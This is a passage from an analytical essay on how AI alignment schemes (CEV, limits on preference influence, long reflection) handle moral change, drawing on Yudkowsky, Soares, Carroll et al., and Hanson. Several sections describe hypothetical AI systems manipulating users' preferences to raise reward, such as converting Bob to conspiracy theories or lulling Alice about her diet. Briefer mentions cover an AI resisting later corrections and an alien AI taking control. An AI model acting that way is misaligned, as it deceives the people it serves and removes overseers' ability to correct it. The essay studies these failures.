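Yudkowsky thinks the programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else. To find a rule that people with opposed values could accept, he imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are clever and cautious enough to fear that they may be morally mistaken. They ask themselves what they would advise an atheist American Jew, as Yudkowsky describes himself, to do if he were building the AI. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless. They need advice that is general enough to correct errors a person does not know he has, and they must be willing to follow it themselves. Yudkowsky thinks they would tell him to extrapolate his values,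 and to include the whole world because they could not get him to include only Muslims. The argument has force among people who suspect they may be wrong, but someone as certain as Luther was about usury would have no reason to accept it.

Yudkowsky admits that the programmers will influence the future even if they hand the decision to humanity, since doing so is itself a decision. If the first version plainly fails, they may try others, but to keep their influence small he suggests a limit of three versions, which he counts as 1.6 bits of influence over the future (log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58).

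He also asks whether the programmers, who may switch the AI off but not steer it, should look at the result before they let the AI act on it. Many Americans in 1800 would have objected to the end of slavery if they could have seen the America of 2000. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage and might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led there. Yudkowsky concludes that something about the distant future is guaranteed to horrify people today, because things will get better. He therefore tentatively suggests a "Last Judge", a person chosen for tolerance who would look at the outcome and answer only yes or no.

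On this view, horror at first sight is not enough to show that a change is indefensible. That seems right about interracial marriage, which an abolitionist might well have accepted after more thought. But horror is sometimes correct, and the Last Judge can give only one answer about an entire future, even though he might admire most of it. One of Yudkowsky's examples of a future shock is that everyone may be uploaded "whether they like it or not", which would be an improvement according to some views and an atrocity according to others.

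### From "Value is Fragile" to the 2025 book

Yudkowsky's tone was harsher by 2009. In *Value is Fragile* he warned that people cannot let go of the steering wheel and still end up with anything of value, although five years earlier he had forbidden the programmers to steer. The two statements are compatible because he objected only to a small team determining the future, and wanted human values, as people would develop them, to continue to determine it.

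He would still have welcomed a civilization vastly unlike ours, provided that it inherited human morals and metamorals. A designer may abandon an old rule to build a better mousetrap, but she relies on a higher rule to judge which mousetraps are better. If she gives up all rules, she ends up with a heap of wood shavings. Similarly, he argues, people can improve on their present morals only if they have some criterion of improvement, and as far as he knows, that criterion exists only in human brains.

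Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), returned to the subject in 2022 in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, where he answers the complaint that a few people would gain too much control. He says those people should use a powerful AI to make the world safe from other dangerous AIs, then hand the larger question to "some healthy process" in which morality can keep developing. He asks readers to imagine that the Romans had fixed their morals for all time. He thinks it would be just as tragic for any modern society to do so, and that the future should be "great on its own terms".

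A reader objected to the phrase "on its own terms" because a future can't have terms of its own. The objection matters because workers edited to love drudgery would also think their world great on its own terms. Soares needs the healthy process to exclude them, so he would have to say what makes a process healthy.

Soares's *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* (2022), which Rob Bensinger expanded from his draft, goes further in welcoming change. Soares wants human values to mature, and hopes that our children's values would baffle him, as children have always baffled their parents. He also gives odds, which he calls unstable guesses. He puts the chance of at least a "weak utopia" at about 82 per cent if humans never build superhuman AI and no aliens or alien AI overrun them. A weak utopia is at least as good as a universe of glorious human civilizations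 with far less needless misery, though it might lose 5 per cent or more of the possible value. If an AI pursued goals that humans would not want, he thinks there is about a 90 per cent chance that the future would contain little or no consciousness but be no worse than an empty universe.

Those odds are hard to reconcile with a fear of all drift. In Soares's first case, people's values would keep changing for ages with no machine to guide them, and he still expects a good result, especially if dissenters can always leave and start again elsewhere. If a randomly chosen alien species took over the universe, he puts the chance of a "pretty good" outcome at about 43 per cent, where "pretty good" means at least as good as filling the universe with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022. He worries most about an AI whose values did not come from human ones or from anything like the evolution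 that produced them.

By the time of the Arbital restatement, Yudkowsky no longer thought CEV a suitable goal for the first powerful AI. He thought that AI should carry out some limited task that removes the immediate danger, and that its builders might agree in advance to attempt CEV next. The purpose had not changed much. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares write that their love for friends and neighbours does not feel so different from their love for whatever strange minds humanity may one day build or meet. They deny that their message is "AIs bad, humans good", and say that rushing to build superhuman AI would ruin their hopes for such minds.

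At least one large developer has published an aim that sounds a little similar. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI asks what kind of AI the world really wants and hopes it will make people collectively the "best version of ourselves", which resembles Yudkowsky's clause about the people we wished we were. But Suleyman's examples are better healthcare, economic growth and new kinds of energy, which people can want without any view about how their values should change. By alignment, he means making an AI care enough about humans not to harm them, a much more modest goal than Yudkowsky's.

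### Nesov's stricter reading

Nesov defended the same project in *Value Deathism*, but he sounds much less accepting of change. He claims that any change in later agents' values is a loss. Taken literally, this means that the baffling children Soares hopes for would be a loss.

The conflict is smaller than it looks, because Nesov explained that by "our values" he meant a fixed idea that does not depend on what anyone in the future happens to want. A fixed idea can still have different consequences as people learn more. "Do whatever people alive today would want after learning the facts and hearing the arguments" is fixed, but following it might mean doing one thing in 2030 and the opposite in 2300. *What does it mean to optimize future*, a reply to Nesov by the LessWrong user red75, makes the related point that improving the future need not mean maximizing a function that someone can write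 down in advance.

The obvious way to reconcile the two readings is therefore to keep the standard by which people revise their values constant and let the particular values change. When Calvin reconsidered interest on loans, he changed a particular value, or at least a rule, by a standard his opponents shared. Nesov need not count that as a loss, and Yudkowsky would call it growth. Both would object if a drug in the water supply had made people accept interest.

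But a standard of revision is not enough. A machine that wants paperclips could learn every fact, consider every argument and know itself perfectly, and it would still want paperclips. This is presumably why Yudkowsky asks that morals be inherited as well as metamorals. People's particular values can change, but they have to start from human ones. Soares makes much the same point about cosmopolitanism, the wish to value strange minds for their own sake. He regards it as a value humans have and should act on, even towards aliens who would happily kill them and lay eggs in their corpses. Carlsmith likewise counts tolerance and pluralism among the values people would bring to the future.

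Holding the standard fixed is also difficult. CEV lets people revise how the AI extrapolates them, so only the starting point is fixed, and each new standard has to be acceptable under the one before. Suppose a society begins with the rule that it will change its morals only after hearing everyone affected. Under this rule it decides to hear only adults, then under the new rule only adults who pass a test, and eventually it consults only a few hundred people. As with Gandhi's pills, each change was acceptable under the standard in force at the time, but the last standard might not have been acceptable under the first.

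Yudkowsky saw part of this. He says a person can ask what definition of wisdom she would choose if she knew more, and then what definition that wiser self would choose, as long as somebody tracks the growing distance from where she began. A limit on the total distance would stop the drift of the society above, but it would also block some real moral progress, because a Roman might need a very long education before he saw what was wrong with slavery.

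Nesov and Yudkowsky would still differ even if they accepted the same standard. Nesov counts every unguided change as a loss, so for him the best policy would prevent all such changes if it could. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to give civilization emergency first aid and then let people do most of the work themselves, which means tolerating much imperfect change for the sake of their independence. Nesov can reply that if people value independence, it is already part of "our values". In that case the two disagree only about how highly people would value it, which neither of them knows.

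### Whether people's reflections would agree

CEV can act only where extrapolated people want the same thing, and they may not. Yudkowsky gives some reasons to hope they will. Many disagreements rest on factual mistakes, which more knowledge would remove. Hatreds also tend to cancel out. Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other, for example, want opposite things, while Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who loved everyone, wanted compatible ones. But he accepts that the answer may be "There is nothing that humanity wants," in which case the AI should stop rather than force an agreement.

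Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* is doubtful about how far people would agree after more moral reflection. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres must still be close together, but if they walk a hundred miles, a slight difference in direction can leave them very far apart. People today have done little moral reflection, so their present agreement may show only that their views have not had much chance to diverge. Some of that agreement also comes from pressure. In 1890, after the United States government had pressed the Mormon Church to end polygamy, the Church's president reported a revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. AI advisers would let each person run billions of reflections from different starting points. That would probably expose many factual errors, but it would also give people's views many more ways to diverge.

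Disagreement would limit CEV more on some questions than on others. On Arbital, Yudkowsky gives the example of people who all want not to be turned into paperclips but will never agree about pizza toppings. The AI should stop them from being turned into paperclips and stay out of the choice of toppings. CEV could therefore block a universe of paperclips even if people still disagreed about most other things after reflection. It would be much less useful for deciding about experience machines, because informed people might split into large, determined camps over them.

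Agreement could also produce a worse outcome than disagreement. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that 80 per cent of people are selfish even after extrapolation, and might vote to let anyone with a powerful enough computer create conscious beings and torture them, since they would lose nothing by it. In 2004 he declined to rule this out in the design, arguing that programmers who adjust the answer until they like it might as well choose the answer themselves.

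The later version on Arbital includes a safeguard. The AI extrapolates everyone, then separately extrapolates the project's contributors, who may only accept or reject the general result. If they reject it, the AI tries again, leaving out the parts of people that would ignore everybody else's wishes if they had the power. If the contributors reject that result too, the AI shuts down. The safeguard would probably stop the torture, but it also gives the contributors a veto that nobody else has. Yudkowsky had hoped to limit that veto to a single Last Judge.

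### The order of the steps

*CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* argues that the more the AI extrapolates people's wishes, the harder it becomes to make those wishes cohere, because people's ideals for themselves differ more than their everyday wants do. A reader proposed combining everyone's wishes first and then extrapolating the result.

Whether the AI combines people's wishes before or after extrapolating them can change the answer. Suppose three villagers all want cheap electricity, and only one of them cares about the fish in the river. If the AI combines their wishes first, it keeps the shared wish for cheap electricity, adds the fact that a dam is the cheapest source, and builds the dam. If it extrapolates each villager's wishes first, a second villager may come to care about the fish once she learns more about them, and two of the three would then oppose the dam. Combining first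 discards a concern before it can spread, so it would tend to preserve present opinion, and in a slave society it might discard the case for abolition. Extrapolating first gives such concerns time to spread, but the extrapolated people may agree on very little.

Yudkowsky was willing to let the AI try two orders of evaluation and use whichever gave a coherent answer. He also accepted that different starting procedures might lead to different final ones, each best by its own standards, as long as people ended up somewhere good to live. One of Soares's critics likewise holds that there is no neutral way to extrapolate people, and that this is all right. The critic and Yudkowsky disagree less than the critic's tone suggests. But their lack of concern is justified only if every likely end point is acceptable, which nobody has shown.

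How the AI combines people's wishes can matter as much as when it does so. Bostrom has suggested that competing views might bargain like parties in a parliament. In his original version, if the talks failed, a randomly chosen delegate would dictate the outcome. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with showing the flaw in this. Suppose 1 per cent of people sincerely want a hell for everybody else, and that hell is a hundred times as bad as the others' heaven is good. If the talks fail, the expected value for the others is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, slightly worse than nothing. They would therefore accept almost any deal to avoid failure, and the 1 per cent could demand the whole future. Yudkowsky agrees that this is reason enough to reject a random dictator as the starting point for bargaining, and says that anyone who cannot reliably spot such a flaw,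 possibly including himself, is not clever enough to implement CEV.

### Whose values the AI starts from

CEV extrapolates the wishes of every human alive when the AI starts and weights them equally. On Arbital, Yudkowsky defends this as the simplest group that everyone involved could agree on. He leaves out other mammals partly because their extrapolated wishes might be very strange, and partly because humans who care about animals can speak for them. He thinks few people would gain much from hurting animals in a world of plenty, so even a small minority that strongly objected should be able to prevent it. He leaves out the dead because the living can include them later if they think it fair, and because the dead cannot fight over being excluded. He includes small children and uncontacted tribes, although they have no power either, because it would be unkind to ignore people who will have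 to live with the result.

A commenter on the page doubted that this group is the obvious choice. A rich person might propose weighting people by their present influence, a traditionalist might include everyone who has ever lived, and a mother of many children might include future generations. If the purpose is to avoid a conflict over the AI, equal weights may be a poor choice, because they take influence from the investors, researchers and officials best placed to cause one. Yudkowsky's main reason, that equal treatment is the least selfish thing the builders could do, is a good moral reason, but it is also one of the values the procedure was supposed to discover rather than assume.

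The choice of whose values to extrapolate would matter little if the Romans, the living and the unborn all reached the same values on reflection. The less their values would converge, the more the choice matters, and the starting date then becomes a moral choice too. If builders waited thirty years while persuasive machines and edited genes changed what people wanted, they would be extrapolating from the changed values.

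## Rules that would stop only the large departures

An AI that changes what people want also changes how they will judge it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore this and order fast food. It is unclear whether the assistant should follow her earlier or later request. In a worse version, its makers have trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up content with a diet that would have horrified her at the start.

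A rule about such changes can block a change that was fine (a *false alarm*), for instance by holding Alice to a diet she has good reason to give up, or allow one that was not (a *miss*). *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* calls for AI systems that avoid both errors, but a stricter rule usually produces fewer misses and more false alarms.

Suppose that one in every thousand proposed changes in values is ruinous, and that a rule blocks 99 per cent of the ruinous changes and 5 per cent of the others. Out of a thousand changes, it will block about 51, of which 50 were fine. The rule is still worth having if a ruinous change does more than about 50 times as much harm as blocking a good one. That is plausible if blocking a change only delays it by a few years. It is much less plausible if the block is permanent, because permanently blocking something like the abolition of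 slavery could itself destroy most of the future's potential value.

### Whose preferences an AI should serve

Engineers often describe an AI's task as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of situations, the actions available, the chance that each action leads from one situation to another, and a fixed reward function that scores each step. The AI looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Carroll and colleagues replace the fixed reward function with one that depends on the person's state of mind, θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change θ as well as the situation. An action may therefore score well by the preferences a person has today and badly by those she will have tomorrow, so somebody has to decide which preferences count.

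In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone, and showing them turns him into a believer. Each showing is worth −100 by his original preferences and +100 by a believer's, while leaving him alone is worth 0. Three showings in a row score −300 by Bob's initial preferences, so an AI using those preferences leaves him alone. By the preferences he has at each moment, they score −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so an AI using those converts him. By his final preferences they score 300, and even a single showing would have been worthwhile.

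Serving initial preferences seems safe here only if Bob doesn't already believe the theories when the AI starts work. If he does, the AI will aim to keep him believing, and to win him back if he begins to doubt. Serving people's initial preferences can also cause them to lose those preferences. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life once he had it. The AI makes him a poet and keeps him one, and he loses 10 points a step as measured by his own later preferences.

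Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and find that each either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious.

| What the AI tries to satisfy | How it fails |
|---|---|
| Preferences at each moment | Miss: it pays to make people easier to please |
| Final preferences | Miss: objections that people have lost count for nothing |
| Initial preferences | False alarm: people cannot grow; it can also miss, as with Derek |
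| The preferences people would have had without the AI | Both: it gives up on helping people improve on that course, and can still push them off it |
| Preferences at each moment, with a ban on altering their course | False alarm: often only inaction is allowed |
| Preferences at the next moment only | Miss: some influence pays off at once, and the AI is less capable |
| One privileged set of preferences, as in CEV | Somebody must choose the set, and the AI can still push people away from it |
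| Every set of preferences the person could come to have ("ParetoUD") | False alarm: often only inaction is allowed |

Making an AI short-sighted helps in Bob's case, where converting him brings a benefit only from the third step. It makes clickbait worse, because clickbait gets a click now but loses the reader's trust later. YouTube explored longer-term planning partly for that reason.

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, allows a policy only if it ranks at least as high as doing nothing under every reachable set of preferences. Bob's two sets of preferences never agree, so the AI can't do anything for him. Applying the rule to a whole society would give every slaveholder a veto.

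These examples are tiny and invented, so they prove that each objective can fail but not that it would fail often. Yet the difficulty remains even though the model assumes the AI knows people's preferences and how they change perfectly. Carroll and colleagues also point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence look desirable. If piano lessons replace the conspiracy theories, Bob becomes a child who protests at first and later loves to play. A formula based only on the scores could not distinguish the two stories.

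### The cost of holding people to their past

Some later work looks harder at false alarms. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a society in which everyone has a personal assistant. Each assistant keeps a running average of its user's past values and pulls the user towards it, while the user also learns from conditions that keep changing. If the values that suit those conditions move at a steady speed v, a single user's values trail behind them by

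lag = (v / w) × (1 + α / λ),

where w is how fast people learn from their surroundings, α is how strongly the assistant pulls, and λ is how fast it updates its picture of the user. In the standard settings α equals λ, so the assistant doubles the lag. If the pull is four times as strong as that, the lag is five times what it would be with no assistant. After a sudden, extreme change in conditions, a simulated population with weak assistants recovered quickly, while one with strong assistants stayed stuck and went on using them.

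In the model, the best values are by definition those that fit current conditions, so holding on to old ones is always a mistake. The competitive world Bostrom describes would reward a taste for endless drudgery, and there the assistants' pull toward old values might be the last thing protecting people. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting a social change can be a moral necessity. Their result shows how harmful false alarms can be, but it doesn't address the harm of failing to resist a bad change.

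Other researchers sort changes by their cause. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that an AI should follow some shifts in people's moral choices and ignore others, depending on what produced them, but concludes that methods for doing this are still lacking. The guidelines in *Who's in Charge?* are a working attempt at such a method. Under them, an AI does not distort a user's values by helping her put into words values she already held, or by correcting a factual mistake that leads her values to adjust. By that standard, the diagram of the slave ship *Brookes* distorted nobody's values. But guidelines for judging a single conversation cannot show how values are drifting across many conversations.

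### Three test cases

A rule for whole societies should at least handle three cases. In the first, the people who run a slaveholding society apply the rule, and it should permit the abolition of slavery.

In the second case, parents choose embryos that are slightly less prone to boredom. Each generation loses a hundredth of the original trait, and every child is content. After a hundred generations, people are happy to repeat one perfect afternoon forever. For this test, that counts as a change to stop, although some of Yudkowsky's readers would not mind it.

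In the third case, an AI with alien goals takes control of the world within a few weeks. Nearly everyone would want to prevent that, so the main question is whether anybody could enforce the rule.

### A fixed list of protected features

The simplest rule is a list of things that no change may remove, such as consciousness, enjoyment and free choice. Such a list requires less agreement than a plan for an ideal society would, and so does CEV's rule of giving warnings more weight than demands.

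Whether a fixed list of values allows abolition depends on who writes it. The Confederate constitution of 1861, for example, forbade Congress to pass any law impairing the right of property in slaves. A commenter on Wei Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* tentatively suggested tying the future to the values of humanity in 2026. He thought that if almost everyone later came to hold values that people in 2026 would hate, some all-consuming ideology had probably taken over. But he admitted that past civilizations would have used the same rule to preserve the worship of God and the obedience of wives.

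A shorter list protects fewer prejudices but is more likely to leave something out. Most people consider boredom a nuisance and might not think to protect it. If they did, they would also have to say how much boredom is enough, since no single generation removes all of it. An alien AI might satisfy a carelessly worded list by keeping a few hundred contented people in an enclosure and using the rest of the galaxy for something else. To enforce a list, people would need tests for items such as consciousness, and they have not agreed on any. They would also need an authority that later majorities could not overrule.

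### Limits on the speed or amount of change

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, want to limit how far an AI may shift its users' preferences. They compare the preferences a person would be expected to have when using the AI with those expected under a baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. Let Δ(t) be the distance between the two at time t. The AI must keep Δ(t) below a ceiling at every moment and keep its sum over the whole period within a budget.

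The ceiling is described as a limit on speed, but as written it limits how far the person has moved from the baseline, however long that took. The budget adds up the distance at every step, so a shift of 0.01 that lasts for 100 steps uses as much of it as a shift of 1 that lasts for one step. A small, permanent improvement would therefore eventually exhaust any budget.

Such a limit applies only to the AI's influence, so abolitionists could still persuade their neighbours, but an AI that helped them might break the limit. Kanwal and Tran concede that comparing with no intervention is inadequate where people's existing preferences contain structural harms such as discrimination.

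A speed limit on all change, whoever causes it, would do more damage, because it would delay good changes too. Parliament imposed a similar delay in 1833, when it required most of the enslaved people it freed to keep working for their former owners as largely unpaid "apprentices", an arrangement that lasted until 1838. Yet any limit loose enough to permit ordinary historical change would also permit the removal of boredom at a hundredth per generation.

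A limit on total change would rule out the loss of boredom, provided the measure gave boredom enough weight. If the measure weighted hundreds of traits equally, losing boredom might count as a smaller change than a religious conversion. Once a society reached the limit, the rule would block good changes along with bad ones.

Values can also shift without anybody being persuaded. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models people who are willing to cooperate if others will. An AI that restricts what its user can do makes promises to cooperate credible, so these people begin to cooperate. That gives selfish people a material advantage, the share of cooperators falls over time, and eventually nobody uses the AI. This would not violate a limit on how far an AI may change each person's preferences, since only the mix of people has changed. Nor would an alien AI that left everyone's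 values intact but ignored them.

All these limits need a way to measure values, and Kanwal and Tran's also needs a reliable estimate of how people would have developed without the AI. Neither exists, and Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure distance, what baseline to use and how large the budget should be.

### An anchor in evolved human nature

Dearnaley looks for an anchor that does not depend on the opinions of one period. Averaging people's values over a longer time would only slow the drift. Only about one in fourteen of the people who have ever lived is alive now, so averaging over all of them would give most of the weight to people who died before modern science.

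He tentatively proposes that a superhuman AI should serve the values people have at the time, but disregard any that result from damage, such as addiction, trauma or deliberate deception. Where those values leave it a choice, it should favour what evolved human instincts approve of, such as happy children, kittens, gardens and water slides. If people edit their inborn motives, the new motives count only if a population with them could survive with Stone Age tools in some natural habitat as well as an evolved species would. Motives from brain implants basically never count.

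Two of Dearnaley's examples show how this would work. Suppose psychopathy is largely genetic and affects 2 to 4 per cent of people. If a society edited it away, psychopaths could evolve again among trusting hunter-gatherers, who would be easy to exploit. The edit therefore would not count, and the AI would have to keep considering what the missing psychopaths would have wanted, which Dearnaley calls inconvenient. In the second example, people edit themselves so that they can dehumanize only a group that has already dehumanized others. Tribes with this trait could still defend themselves and would, he thinks, outcompete tribes without it, so this edit would count.

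A rule that anchors values to evolved instincts would have allowed abolition, because abolition required no change in anyone's genes and the AI would disregard attitudes based on false beliefs about the enslaved. But those instincts are also compatible with slavery, so the rule would not have required abolition.

The rule probably forbids the loss of boredom, since foragers who never tired of one valley might starve when the game left. But if geneticists could replace boredom with the efficient exploration that Yudkowsky describes, the edited people might survive on the savanna better than we would, and the rule would then allow the edit. Dearnaley's test measures fitness, which only partly overlaps with what people care about.

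Builders would have to put the anchor into the AI's permanent goal before values had changed much, and they might get only one attempt, because the AI would resist later corrections. Dearnaley describes the result as a "posthumous veto" over our descendants and is not sure anyone should install it. The anchor also would not restrain a second AI built without it, unless the first AI was strong enough to stop the second.

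### Keeping changes reversible

A society could insist on being able to undo any change in its values, without deciding which values are good. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that the more an AI can shape people's preferences, the stronger the need for reversibility, disclosure and ways to contest what it does. Kanwal and Tran similarly want an AI to preserve a person's options, including her ability to change her mind, when it is unsure what she wants.

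A change could count as reversible if people have the means to go back, or only if they are also willing to. If the means are enough, removing boredom counts as reversible as long as somebody stores the old genes, although the people who could use them might no longer want to, as with Gandhi's pills. But a successful moral reform often removes the wish to undo it, just as a successful manipulation does. If willingness is also required, abolishing slavery does not count as reversible, because hardly anyone in a society that has abolished slavery wants it back.

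A more useful test would be whether people can still understand the case for reversing a change and act on it if it convinces them. Abolition passes, since anyone can read the old defences of slavery and see why they fail. Losing the capacity for boredom might not pass, because people who cannot be bored may be unable to understand what they are missing.

An alien AI that nobody can switch off would break the rule under any interpretation. Enforcing the rule would require someone to keep the old genes, records and off switches usable for centuries, even during periods when nobody expected to need them.

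### A long period of reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill want humanity to postpone irreversible choices until it has a better idea of what is worth choosing. *Long reflection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists proposed lengths for this period, from centuries to perhaps a million years. In Ord's scheme, people first reduce the risk of catastrophe to a low and stable level, then reflect, and only then try to achieve their full potential. Genetic improvement of human biology is one of the steps he thinks should wait. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* quotes MacAskill imagining people who have far more powerful technology than ours but hold back from settling the stars.

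A rule that postpones irreversible changes until people have thought them over would stop the removal of boredom for as long as the rule lasted, but it could easily delay the abolition of slavery too. A planter could call emancipation irreversible and ask for another century of thought, while slavery continued because it already existed. When a society delays ending an injustice in order to reflect, the people living under that injustice continue to suffer.

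Robin Hanson criticizes the long reflection in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*. He argues that many small local choices are correlated, and that within a few decades they often add up to changes that would be extremely hard to undo. Preventing all such changes for centuries would take much stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war. Ord hopes to achieve security with the "bare minimum" of binding international constraints, but Hanson thinks a ban on irreversible change would need an actual world government. He adds that people would get used to a static society and might come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever.

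Hanson's argument is strongest against a ban on every irreversible change. He grants that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time, which could be enough to delay edits to human motives. But a reflection lasting ten thousand years would span 400 generations, long enough for values to drift a great deal in small steps, so the people who finished it might share few values with those who started it.

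The scheme also assumes that people have already dealt with dangers like an alien AI. Felix Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that they could do so without making some of the momentous decisions the reflection was meant to inform. Dai thinks people are too bad at philosophy and too easy to manipulate for time alone to help. He wants them to spend a long period correcting such flaws, and expects real security only near the end of it. Ord replied that he sees the two ideas as parts of the same thing. He would continue the messy process by which people have improved morally so far, and worries that a more formal one could get stuck.

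### Separate communities

If communities develop independently, a mistake in one need not ruin the rest. Suppose ten communities each have an independent 50% chance of breeding out boredom. The chance that all ten do so is about one in a thousand (0.5¹⁰). Communities that kept boredom could also observe and describe what had happened to those that lost it.

The choices are unlikely to stay independent. In simulations by Tomašev and colleagues, the wider society pulled people away from the values that suited their own community, and their assistants then kept them there. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) found sudden, lasting drops in diversity after new versions of OpenAI's GPT models were released. A feedback loop in which models learn people's beliefs and repeat them back could explain this, but so could a change in who was using the models. Unequal growth is another threat. A community whose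 workers never get bored might well grow 1 per cent a year faster than another of the same size, which would make it about 21,000 times as large as the other after a thousand years.

Separation gives a different kind of false alarm on slavery, because it protects slaveholding communities from outside interference. A right to leave would fix much of this, since slavery would collapse if enslaved people could walk away and others had to let them in. The US Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 did the opposite by requiring free states to help return people who had escaped. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* offers some support for exit in general. In its model, if people can refuse to deal with one another, the AI can sustain cooperation without favouring selfish people, though other outcomes remain possible.

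Separate communities therefore need someone to guarantee the right to leave. They also need someone to inspect them all, since a single community that built an alien AI could end the arrangement for everyone.

### Combining the rules

| Rule | Abolition | Slow loss of boredom | Alien AI | What enforcement needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | False alarm if slaveholders write it | Miss unless boredom is listed | Forbidden if the list is well worded | Agreed tests and an authority majorities cannot overrule |
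| Speed limit | Delayed | Miss | Miss if it leaves people's values alone | A measure of values |
| Limit on the total | Allowed until the allowance runs out | Caught if boredom has enough weight | Miss if it leaves people's values alone | A measure of values and long records |
| Evolved anchor | Allowed | Probably caught | Not stopped unless the anchored AI is stronger | The right goal in the first powerful AI |
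| Reversibility | Allowed unless people must want to go back | Miss if stored genes are enough | Forbidden | Working means of return, kept for centuries |
| Long reflection | Possibly delayed | Caught while it lasts | Must be dealt with first | Worldwide control of irreversible acts |
| Separate communities | False alarm without a right to leave | Partly caught | Miss if one community builds it | Free exit and inspection |

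Since the rules fail in different cases, a society might use several and act when any one of them is broken. Suppose that each of three rules misses 30 per cent of ruinous changes and gives a false alarm on 5 per cent of harmless ones. If their errors are independent, together they miss under 3 per cent of the ruinous changes but give false alarms on about 14 per cent of the harmless ones. The combination makes sense only if a false alarm does little harm, so an alarm should lead to a public argument and a pause that ends on a set date unless people renew it.

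Such a pause would do little harm in the case of the loss of boredom. Parents would wait some years to edit their children while others compared the edited generations with people whose families had declined. But a pause before abolition would be a disaster for the people still enslaved. An exception could allow any change that frees people held by force to go ahead immediately. Slaveholders can hardly deny using force when they pay for patrols, though they may deny that slavery is wrong.

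Neither the pause nor the exception helps against an alien AI, because it would act before people finished debating. People would have to prevent anyone from building one, and whoever was strong enough to do that everywhere could also impose their own values on everybody else.

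## Whether one generation may limit the values of later ones

Anyone strong enough to stop the worst departures everywhere would also have power over people not yet born, who cannot object. In 2010 Robin Hanson thought seeking such power was riskier than letting values drift. He has since argued that the fear of AI is mostly the old fear of descendants who are stronger than their elders and want different things. If so, a plan to set the values of AI is one generation's attempt to control its successors, and the plan's supporters need to explain what entitles them to do that.

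### Hanson's case against "value totalitarians"

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued in "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" that machines might surpass people at science, manufacturing and strategy, and might then destroy what people value unless someone designed them to preserve it. In a short reply, reprinted in the post *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, Hanson quotes a passage from their chapter but replaces "machines" or "AI" with "descendants". The passage still makes sense, and he concludes that their worry doesn't depend much on whether the newcomers are artificial, or even intelligent.

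His own explanation starts from three long trends. Humanity's power has grown, the growth has accelerated, and values have changed faster whenever power grew faster. Because lifespans have not shortened, each person now lives through more change than people used to, and older people share the world with younger, more powerful people whose values they dislike.

In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases conversations in which Hanson says that the economy took about 250,000 years to double in the time of foragers, took about 1,000 years a few centuries ago, and takes about 15 years now. Suppose, more simply than Hanson does, that values shift by the same amount with every doubling. Over 60 years of adult life, a forager would have seen 0.0002 of such a shift, a peasant would have seen 0.06, and a person today would see 4. If AI made the economy double every year,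 an adult would see 60 shifts over the same period.

Parents have always tried to pass on their values, with modest success. As Hanson reads them, Muehlhauser and Salamon want much more than that, including descendants with a transparent design and a clearly defined utility function, and a world that slows down until somebody knows how to make that function stable and desirable. Hanson calls people with this aim "value totalitarians", by analogy with political totalitarians, who control social institutions in detail to prevent unwanted political change and will sacrifice economic growth to do it. In his analogy, value totalitarians would control everything related to values and would sacrifice growth in humanity's abilities.

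Hanson doubts that the plan is feasible. Transparent AI would have to arrive early and work efficiently, and either every team would have to agree on good values or the first successful team would have to stop all the others. He is also wary of the concentrated power this would require. He observes that people teach their children values but are revolted by brainwashing so thorough that a child can no longer question those values. He still admits that value totalitarianism is an option worth considering.

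In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) uses a similar argument against Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the process that shaped a mind reveals little about what the mind will want in new circumstances. For example, evolution gave people a taste for sugar, but people then invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and provides almost no energy. A powerful AI may therefore come to want things its makers never intended, and kill everyone in pursuit of them. Yudkowsky and Soares also think that few possible minds are joyful, so the AI's own life would probably be worth little.

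Hanson replies that this reasoning would condemn any descendants changed by selection or training. If we divide the creatures of the future into a small group, "us", and a big group, "them", the same reasoning implies that we should expect them to kill us and should prevent them from existing, because we can't predict what they will want and they will be stronger. But by then our own group will have changed too, and we should expect it to be as joyless as theirs, so it is unclear why anyone should care which group survives. Hanson finds this absurd, so he rejects some of the premises. He thinks that joy is probably common among minds, that a creature's past training gives some evidence of what it will later want, and that people might have a long time to reward or discourage what AIs do.

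Hanson's objection succeeds only if human descendants could come to differ from us as much as AI might. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to have a psychology "almost absolutely different" from anything that human evolution and culture have produced. Hanson thinks culture makes people very pliable and suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares regard it as minor compared with DNA.

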